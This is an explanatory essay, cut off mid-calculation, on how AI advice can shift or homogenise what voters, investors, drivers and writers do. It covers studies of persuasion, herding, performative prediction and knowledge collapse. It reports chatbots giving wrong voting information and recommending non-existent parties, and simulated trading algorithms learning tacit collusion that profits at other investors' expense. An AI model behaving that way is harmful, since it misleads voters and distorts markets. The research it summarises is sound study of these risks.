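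By then people had also built voting aids on language models. A member of parliament complained that some of them recommended parties that did not exist. The interior minister shared the concern in written answers, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), but had no figures on how many voters had used the tools. No Dutch body had the power to act against them. The creator of one, which ran on Claude, had already taken it offline.

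Chatbots were also recommending candidates to American voters before the midterms, according to McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In NPR's test, four out of five chatbots listed candidates when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

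### Moving the average or pushing people apart

The Dutch chatbots didn't favour one side much. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the advice favoured the PVV and 25% favoured GroenLinks-PvdA. An audit that measured only the average left-right lean of the advice could have missed that the centre had nearly disappeared from it.

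A slant that is the same for everyone moves the average, while an assistant that agrees with each user can push people apart. Suppose three voters stand at 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from left to right. A common slant of 5 points moves them to 35, 55 and 75, so the average rises by 5 and the distance between the outer two stays at 40. An assistant that encourages each voter's existing view might also move the third voter to 75, but move the first to 25 and leave the second at 50. The average would then stay at 50, while the distance between the outer two would grow to 50.

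The evidence for the first effect is better. When researchers have a chatbot argue for a position, people move towards it, including people who opposed it at first. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. These experiments show that a common slant could move the average if it were strong enough. They can't show which effect is larger, because they didn't include a chatbot that agreed with everyone. The Dutch test is evidence of the second pattern in advice from ordinary chatbots that nobody had told to persuade. Whether that advice drives voters apart is still unknown. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people an agreeable, slanted or balanced assistant and measuring both the average and the spread of their views.

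### Correcting false beliefs

Sometimes a population's beliefs ought to move in one direction. In the best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Across nine such trials in a review cited by Velez and colleagues, the conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If a billion people gave up the same false belief after reading the same accurate answer, opinion would become less varied, but nobody would have reason to regret that.

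The benefit depends on the answer being right. In a study of seven chatbots before the midterms, 13.9% of answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. The size of a shift therefore doesn't show whether evidence or undue influence caused it.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. This is worrying because true claims should work better than false ones if people are being persuaded by evidence. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These findings are only correlations. A firmer test would be to give some people an accurate version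 of a case and similar people an inaccurate version.

Accuracy isn't enough, though, because an assistant can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. In the open conversations about basic income, the chatbot argued for the policy to its opponents and against it to its supporters, and both groups changed their views. Perhaps each group heard good points that were new to them and ended up with a more balanced view, or perhaps any fluent case for the other side would have changed their views just as much. Researchers could test which explanation is right by following the conversation with an equally long and capable reply to the chatbot's arguments. If the evidence favours the new view, a change of mind based on that evidence should mostly survive the reply, while one that came from hearing a single side should mostly disappear. It would also help to tell people beforehand which way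 the assistant leans, since influence that works only when people don't know about it is hard to defend.

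## Could AI advice make investors buy and sell together?

Herding means many investors buy or sell the same assets at the same time. It can do harm even when the advice behind it is good, because each sale lowers the price the next seller gets.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, bad news makes them worth $97, and an assistant tells everyone who asks to sell. That is sound advice for someone with 100 shares. But few buyers are ready at short notice, so assume that every 100,000 shares sold in a day lower the price by $1. If 20,000 users with 100 shares each follow the advice that day, they sell two million shares and push the price down to $80. The first 15% of the shares sell for $97 or more. The rest sell for less than they are worth, and the average price is $90. If only 200 users had asked, the price would have dropped by 20 cents and the same advice would have helped all of them.

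So far, the buyers have gained what the sellers lost, but forced selling spreads the losses to other investors. Suppose a fund has borrowed money to buy a million of these shares, and its lender makes it sell if the price falls below $85. With the price at $80, the fund has to sell, and its sales take the price to $70. A second fund of the same size has to sell if the price falls below $75, and its sales take the price to $60, though neither fund has changed its mind about the company. If many investors have exit points at similar prices, one fall can trigger all of them. The price will probably recover once other buyers notice the bargain, but by then both funds will have sold.

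### Crashes before language models

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a rule for selling as prices fall to limit losses. The rule makes sense for one fund, which can expect to find buyers, but that day many funds followed it at once. According to the presidential commission that investigated the crash, portfolio insurers sold stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the market) equivalent to about $4 billion of shares. That was over 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding trades by the exchange's own market-makers. Economists still disagree about how much this selling contributed to the crash, since share prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

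The losses of August 2007 are a closer parallel, because the investors involved had not knowingly adopted the same strategy. Many quantitative funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, had done well for years and then lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys shares that have just done badly and bets against ones that have just done well. It lost nearly 7% in three days and regained almost 6% on the fourth. With the borrowing that such funds commonly used, the three-day loss would have been about a quarter of a fund's capital.

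Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. The quick rebound fits this explanation, because news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. But they inferred this from prices, and nobody has published the trades that would confirm it.

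### Retail investors who ask chatbots

Retail investors, who trade with their own money, are the most likely to take advice straight from a chatbot. Most of the retail investors surveyed by the investment company Betterment used generative AI to inform financial decisions, according to Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025).

Chatbots seem to recommend similar portfolios to different people. *One Size Fits None*, a 2026 study of investment advice from four models, measured how much the portfolios recommended to different clients overlapped. The portfolios were moderately diversified, but clients received much the same one. When the models could search the web, all four spread each client's money more widely, but three of them also made the clients' portfolios more similar. With those three, web search better protected each client against the failure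 of one company but left the clients as a group more exposed to the same shocks.

The advice does respond to what people say about themselves. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested models on 800 households. Repeating the same question changed the recommended share of stocks by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but changing a household's stated risk tolerance by one level changed it by 19.5 to 28.5 points. Real households one level apart in risk tolerance differ by about 10 points in the share of stocks they hold, but the comparison is weak because households are slow to adjust their holdings.

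This sensitivity makes advice more varied in normal times, when people differ in how much risk they want, but it could make advice more alike in a crash. If falling prices made a million users describe themselves as one level more cautious, they would all receive advice to move roughly a fifth to a quarter of their money out of stocks, though they might not follow it.

Different companies' models also start with different risk profiles. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found that Llama leaned conservative, Gemini was moderate and GPT was moderately aggressive. These differences would make investors less likely to buy and sell together if similar numbers used each model. But ChatGPT alone accounted for 77% of traffic to the top 60 generative AI tools in April 2025, according to an estimate cited by He (2026) in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*.

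Giving many investors similar advice could also steady a market. Axios notes that ChatGPT is likely to mention that stocks have always recovered in the past. If millions of worried people read this during a panic, fewer might sell. The index funds that nearly all of Collier's models recommended are also meant for people who seldom trade. Shared advice is dangerous when it is to sell, or to buy something that few people are selling.

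### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

He looked for herding in real trades by studying 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, he compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%, and measures of disagreement among investors rose. Stocks also moved together less. The single pattern that best explained their joint movements accounted for 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages and 17.0% at other times. Volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, while volatility specific to individual firms fell by 12.1%.

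In He's interpretation of this finding, ChatGPT gives investors the same beliefs, so mistakes that would have cancelled out add up instead. Price movements support this interpretation. After heavy retail selling, prices kept falling for some minutes and then recovered within days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages.

However, it is hard to see how a 6.3% drop in the number of retail trades could remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. Professional investors may have lost access too, or the market may have been calmer for other reasons during the outages, which lasted only about 35 hours in total. He found a similar drop in retail trading after excluding outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but that doesn't rule out every other difference. The study also has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT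 or which accounts used it.

After heavy retail buying, prices tended to stay higher over the next five days rather than reversing as they did after sales. This is what would happen if the buyers had learned something useful. An earlier study of outages by Cheng and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT makes trading better informed. According to Singapore Management University, trading in that study did not drop markedly until about half an hour into an outage, so people were probably using ChatGPT for research and placing the trades themselves. Even-Tov and colleagues found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them to diversify.

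Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied records of real questions and answers in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They associate AI use with better-informed trading but lower liquidity, and they found that the mood of the AI's answers tracked the same day's unusual price movements. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the AI echoes the market's mood and has no independent influence on trading. If that is right, the AI did not start the price movements, but repeating the market's mood to many investors at once could still strengthen them.

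A market can become more fragile even as each investor gets better information. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research which found that retail trading has looked more like professional trading since ChatGPT's release, especially around companies' earnings calls. This helps amateurs who used to be at a disadvantage. But retail investors have often bought what others were selling, and a study by He found that they traded against overnight price movements more strongly when ChatGPT was unavailable. If retail investors come to think like professionals, there will be fewer buyers when professionals want to sell.

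### Funds with the same models or data

Professional funds can move far more money than retail investors, but there is less evidence about how shared AI affects their trading. The concern is much the same as in August 2007. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Two days later, the European Central Bank published research on banks' and asset managers' dependence on a few AI providers. It found that a shared technology can expose firms to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

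Buying models from different providers may not help if the models read the same documents. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models analysts' reports on companies, with the rating at the top altered. On average, the models followed the false rating about 30% of the time, ranging from 10% to 60%. Funds that use different models could therefore still make the same trade because their models followed the same analyst's rating.

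Funds also crowd into the same positions without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that hedge funds pursue similar strategies with borrowed money in many countries' government bonds. According to the Bank's market contacts, funds that were reducing their borrowing helped push up the interest rate on French government debt. Researchers measuring the effect of a shared AI model would have to separate it from this kind of crowding.

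### Agents that trade for themselves

AI agents can place trades without human approval. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether such agents herd by repeating a laboratory experiment first run with finance professionals. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. If the first few all buy, later ones may ignore their own clues and buy too, which economists call an information cascade. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the language models followed their own clues 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

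The result is reassuring about imitation, but imitation is only one cause of herding. Each agent in the experiment had its own clue, whereas in a real market thousands of copies of a model may read the same company announcement and interpret it the same way. They would then all make the same trade, even though each was relying on its own judgment. Hansen and Lee could also induce the agents to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximize profit. Nobody has yet tested whether agents herd more when a market is under stress.

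Several teams have built simulated markets in which language models trade with one another. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread from agent to agent and produced bubbles. In another simulation, agents with similar instructions behaved in correlated ways. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. People often fail to act on what they believe, which spreads out their trades. Agents that reached the same view would probably trade on it at the same time.

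*Dissecting AI Trading* also suggests that regulators could steady markets by adding "cognitive guardrails" to agents' instructions. This might work, but a mandatory instruction would give all the agents one more thing in common, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

Trading agents can also learn to trade less aggressively as a group. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that have private information and learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning rather than language models. A trader's large orders move the price and reveal its private information, and if several such traders compete hard, they use up one another's profits. The simulated traders learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate.

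Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the algorithms learn to retaliate when the price shows that a trader has been too aggressive. They trade aggressively in return, which makes restraint more profitable. In the second, algorithms that learn in the same way pick up the same biases, which happen to make them all trade too cautiously. The algorithms make no agreement in either case, so an inspector would not find one by examining a single algorithm.

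Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word can't apply to algorithms that have none. This objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but in the simulation the traders still make extra profit at other investors' expense, and prices still become less informative. Real markets, however, have many more participants, some of whom would try to take that profit for themselves.

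### What regulators say and what they can measure

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in 2024 that shared AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and so amplify market stress. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the EU's markets regulator have also warned that generative AI could cause herding.

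The Bank of England has grown more concerned about AI in financial markets. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

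The committee judged that month that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, as summarized in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also considered their use in the most important financial functions limited so far. In a survey of British financial firms published in October, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

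Regulators have little data on whether AI is making trades more alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists market correlations among the risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor". The FSB received 28 responses to its member survey, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Few of them collected any data on AI-related correlations, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Firms can describe their own models but can't know whether their rivals' models are about to make the same trade.

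Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarizes 12 practices for the responsible use of AI that the Board proposed in June 2026. They cover matters such as board oversight, model selection and human supervision within each institution. These are sensible precautions, but funds could follow all 12 and still crowd into the same trade.

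To study the market as a whole, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are simulating one with language models as portfolio managers, in a project called Project Logos. Its aims include finding out what makes the agents' behaviour correlated and whether they amplify stress. Breeden said such work could also test safeguards, including mechanisms like circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a market.

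Nobody appears to have traced a real market fall to shared AI advice. The study by He comes closest, but it concerns ordinary trading during outages, not a crash. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because one would be hard to trace. After the 1987 crash, investigators could add up the portfolio insurers' sales because a fairly small number of institutions had made them. To do the same for chatbots, they would have to match millions of private conversations held by AI companies with trades recorded by brokers.

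## What happens when AI advice changes what it predicts?

Traffic advice can be self-defeating, like the tip about the quietest hour at the swimming pool. Traffic advice is a good example of performative prediction because the harm is easy to calculate.

Suppose two roads lead into a town, and each takes 20 + 20*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who choose it. If drivers split evenly, everyone arrives in 30 minutes. Now suppose that a share *a* of them follow an assistant that recommends whichever road was faster yesterday, while the rest still split evenly. The recommended road gets (1 + *a*)/2 of the traffic and takes 30 + 10*a* minutes. The other road gets (1 − *a*)/2 and takes 30 − 10*a* minutes. The average trip is therefore

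(1 + a)/2 × (30 + 10a) + (1 − a)/2 × (30 − 10a) = 30 + 10a² minutes

If a tenth of drivers follow the advice, the average trip gets six seconds longer. If half do, it gets two and a half minutes longer, and if everyone does, ten minutes. The harm grows with the square of adoption because each extra follower slows the recommended road and adds to the number of people delayed on it.

The next day the assistant recommends the other road, which was faster, and the jam moves there. A reviewer who compared the advice with the latest travel times would find it correct every day. A trial with 1% of drivers would add less than a tenth of a second to the average trip, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either.

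Fresher data may not be enough to prevent this, because a trip's travel time is known only when the trip is over. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a motorway with a stalled vehicle and a bypass around it. After cars built up on the motorway, it took about the duration of one trip for the reported travel time to rise. When drivers chose their route by travel time, traffic kept swinging between the two roads.

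### Stable and optimal predictions

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. A square graph shows why, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. On the two roads, a forecast of 30 minutes for each would come true if it led drivers to split evenly, but the assistant never makes that forecast because it always names one road.

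Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Developers usually look for the model with the smallest average error, or loss, on a fixed collection of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

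PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear while it is in use. Retraining a stable model on fresh data therefore produces the same model.

The two can differ, for example, when a bank predicts defaults. Suppose half its applicants are safer and half are riskier. If everyone paid the same interest, 30% of the safer half and 70% of the riskier half would default. The bank charges more interest where it expects more defaults, and higher interest makes default more likely. Suppose that for each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

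| | Forecast default rates | Actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% and 70% | 26% and 74% |
| Stable model | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% |
| Optimal model | 16.7% and 83.3% | 23.3% and 76.7% |

The stable model's forecasts are right on average, and an audit of past loans would confirm them. But one in fifteen defaults among the riskier applicants happens only because of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them. The optimal model exaggerates, but its average squared error is slightly lower because it pushes the two groups further apart, making each applicant's outcome easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to predictive accuracy, and riskier applicants do worst under this model.

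Sometimes a prediction is meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts. Schools across Wisconsin have used a system that predicts which students will drop out. If it works, some of those students get help and stay in school.

### When retraining settles down

If the bank keeps retraining, its forecast for riskier applicants goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable forecast of 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way under three conditions, if the numbers in them fit together:

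- **The data respond gradually.** When the model's settings change by some amount, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that amount. A small update can't cause a large change in behaviour.
- **The loss is smooth.** When the data or the settings change a little, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times as much. Slightly different data can't pull training in a very different direction.
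- **The loss is strongly convex.** It curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ. There is then a single best model for any given data, and a small change in the data can't move it far.

Retraining converges to a stable model if ε is less than γ/β, which means that people respond weakly enough compared with how strongly the data determine the best model. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

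If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that resembles the two roads. A forecast of ½ or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower forecast makes it 1. Retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, and each is off by 1, the largest possible error. No stable forecast exists. The optimal forecast is ½, which is off by ½.

The theorem doesn't directly cover large neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that applies the condition to a model's predictions instead of its settings, which makes convergence easier to prove for these networks.

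### How far a provider can steer people

A provider can do this kind of damage only if people respond to its system. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far it can move them. For every change the provider could make to its system, compare what each person would do with and without the change, and average the difference over everyone. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

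P = maximum over changes f of the average over people u of distance(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. On the two roads, reversing the recommendation moves a share *a* of drivers to the other road, so the assistant's performative power is *a*. A provider with no performative power can only fit its predictions to what people already do, while one with a lot can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable.

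In a theoretical market, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can personalize its decisions. Competition reduces this power, and two firms with interchangeable services may have none. But the measure covers only one provider at a time. If two assistants each have half the followers and both recommend yesterday's faster road, each can move only *a*/2 of the drivers, but the average trip still takes 30 + 10*a*² minutes. Competition therefore doesn't protect drivers if the competitors give the same advice.

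Outsiders can estimate a lower limit for performative power by testing the effect of a single change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a browser-extension experiment that shifted up to 66% of the traffic to the top search position. An assistant's power over political opinions may be much smaller, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed American voters' views on basic income.

### Writers and models that learn from each other

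Traffic advice can change traffic within minutes. Language has a slower feedback loop, in which people pick up phrases from models and developers train new models on what people write.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this loop mathematically. Each writer has a preferred style, and through repeated use of an assistant ends up at a mixture:

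final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

The number λ measures how far the writer conforms. Suppose one writer likes to use "however" instead of "but" 10% of the time, another 50%, and the assistant does so 80% of the time. If λ is ½ for both writers, they end up here:

| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Shared, never updated | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
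| Shared, retrained on both writers | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Personalized, with two-thirds of its feedback from its own user | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

Retraining brings the shared model down from 80% to 30%, the average of what the two writers prefer, but it doesn't restore the lost variety. If everyone conforms to the same degree, λ, a shared model shrinks every gap between writers to 1 − λ of its original size, whether or not developers retrain it. With personalized models, the fraction is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), where ρ is the share of a model's feedback that comes from its own user. The gap keeps its original size if all the feedback comes from that user.

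So retraining doesn't have to make writing more uniform with every round. However, when Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, a retrained shared model reduced variety faster and further than a fixed one. Full personalization left three times as much variety as no personalization. They did not estimate the settings from real writers, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen in practice. The simulation also assumes that people's preferences never change. If people come to like words they read often, such as "however", the gaps could keep shrinking.

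Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform to a fixed shared model. Conforming makes a text easier to read, but the writer gives up some personal style, and other writers lose a contrast that made them stand out. Writers ignore this loss to others, so they conform too much. For example, suppose readability has a weight of 3, while keeping one's own style and standing out each have a weight of 1. Writers then go two-thirds of the way to the model's style. Going halfway would be best for the group and would leave 2.25 times as much variety as going two-thirds of the way. But if nobody cares about standing out, writers' own choices are also best for the group, and the convergence is useful standardization.

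### Lock-in of beliefs

Beliefs can circulate in the same way. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study lock-in, in which an idea becomes dominant and stays so while the alternatives fade away. (This is a different Qiu from the one who compared model families.)

In their mathematical model, a group of people estimate some quantity. At each step everyone makes a new, imprecise measurement and hears an AI's summary of what the whole group believes. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although their own earlier opinions are already in it. The AI then learns from their updated opinions and counts the same evidence again. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

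number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

If this value is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the old evidence and everyone reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI are both just over 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But this assumes that the AI treats each person's view as independent evidence. If it gave the whole group the weight of one person, its trust in each member would be 0.01, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow.

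They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. However, the simulated people received no new evidence, and in the mathematical model, new evidence can bring a group back to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of this loop in WildChat, which contains about 838,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT models over a year. If the loop exists, users' messages should become less varied, especially after the release of a new version that has learned from more recent human data. The researchers looked mainly at ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version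 changes they could examine, though one of these results depended on the measure used. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates showed less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

This study is the closest thing to a field test of the whole loop, though Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. It covers only three version changes, and something else may have changed at the same time. It also doesn't show that the new versions had learned their users' views and were repeating them. People often use chatbots to get tasks done, so their messages may reveal little about what they believe.

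### Knowledge collapse

Loops like these could also affect what a society knows. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

Peterson simulated 25 people who could learn in the traditional way, use a cheaper AI, or not learn at all. The model represented knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Traditional learning drew on the whole curve, but the AI left out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. People earned more when what they learned brought public knowledge closer to the truth, so they had a reason to look for neglected ideas. Even so, when the AI was 20% cheaper than traditional learning, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when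 the two cost the same.

The result depends on an AI that leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve. When the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the centre, the effect was minimal. Public knowledge kept narrowing only if new generations replaced old ones and mistook the narrower range for everything there was to know. Otherwise, it stopped narrowing at or before the AI's limits.

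Even an AI that left nothing out could cause harm by giving people less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and that the same effort produces both. Someone who studies bonds to decide how to invest their savings also learns things that can help others. If an assistant tells them what to buy, they make a good investment but add nothing to general knowledge. In the model, if people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate advice makes this more likely, so a reviewer who approved only the most accurate answers could increase the risk.

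*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. It also doubts the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model. There, AI-generated knowledge keeps the total above zero but doesn't prevent the decline unless it can fully replace human effort. They suggest making advice deliberately less precise, which the critique considers infeasible in most cases. Both papers favour better ways to pool human knowledge.

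### Loops outside the models

The traffic loop has the strongest real-world evidence. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites documented cases of local congestion linked to navigation apps. It also estimates the effect on whole cities by simulating traffic in which some drivers follow routes from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but as more drivers did, the reduction shrank, disappeared or turned into an increase.

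Researchers have also observed the first half of the knowledge loop. Acemoglu and colleagues cite strong evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell because people turned to AI. People also seem to read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These declines show that people contribute less to shared sources, but not that they know less.

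Researchers have measured changes in people's writing since ChatGPT's release, but nobody has shown that those changes altered later models and that those models then changed people's writing again. The effect of training models directly on AI text is clearer, at least in the laboratory. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, quality decays, which researchers call model collapse. In an example Peterson reproduces, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) attributes model collapse to limited samples of text, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training. Commercial developers still have human text to train on, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining stabilises if the amount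 of generated data is small enough.

Assistants that search the web can create a loop without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated models that answer questions from documents they wrote themselves, and found that their responses collapsed. Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully solve this. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article by hand using its list, which no detector would flag.

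Several things can weaken these loops. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) found in a model that roads could carry more cars before they jammed if drivers saw travel times averaged over a longer period, at least when the information was fairly out of date. Giving the information to only some drivers also helped, because the others chose at random. Drivers also have a reason to stop following bad advice, since followers on the two roads travel for 10*a* minutes longer than the average driver who ignores the assistant. Similarly, a market price that falls too far attracts buyers.

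People can also go back to learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning but leaves the population no better off, because too few people keep knowledge up to date. The paradox persisted when people had access to an AI, but disappeared when they could relearn something themselves after the AI's answer had failed. This works only if they notice the failure, as a driver stuck in a jam will. Someone reading lists of films won't notice that a film has dropped off all of them.

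## Which statistics would reveal these harms?

Someone can notice that a film is missing by counting the films in a thousand lists, but not by reading one list. Each of the four routes to harm needs its own kind of count, because a statistic that finds one kind of harm can miss the others.

| Route | Statistic | What it misses | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | Difference in means: the average of one set of answers minus the average of another | Slants that cancel out across users | Anyone who can question the model; the provider, for real conversations |
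| Loss of variety | Entropy, concentration or pairwise similarity | Which answer dominates, and whether that is bad | The same, plus the sites where people publish |
| Simultaneous action | Correlation between people's choices and their timing | Whether AI or a shared event such as news caused it | Brokers, employers and public agencies |
| Feedback | Change in behaviour after adoption | Other changes in the same period | The provider for adoption, others for behaviour |

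### An audit of one question

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same question while posing as 1,000 users who differ in age, job and writing style. The model gives four equally good answers, in shares of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The auditor compares these with the same model's shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before post-training concentrated its replies on the most common answer.

Adding up the squares of the shares gives the concentration, which is the chance that two randomly chosen users got the same answer. One divided by the concentration is the effective number of options, or how many equally common answers would give the same chance:

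1 / (0.64² + 0.27² + 0.08² + 0.01²) = 1 / 0.489 ≈ 2.0

1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

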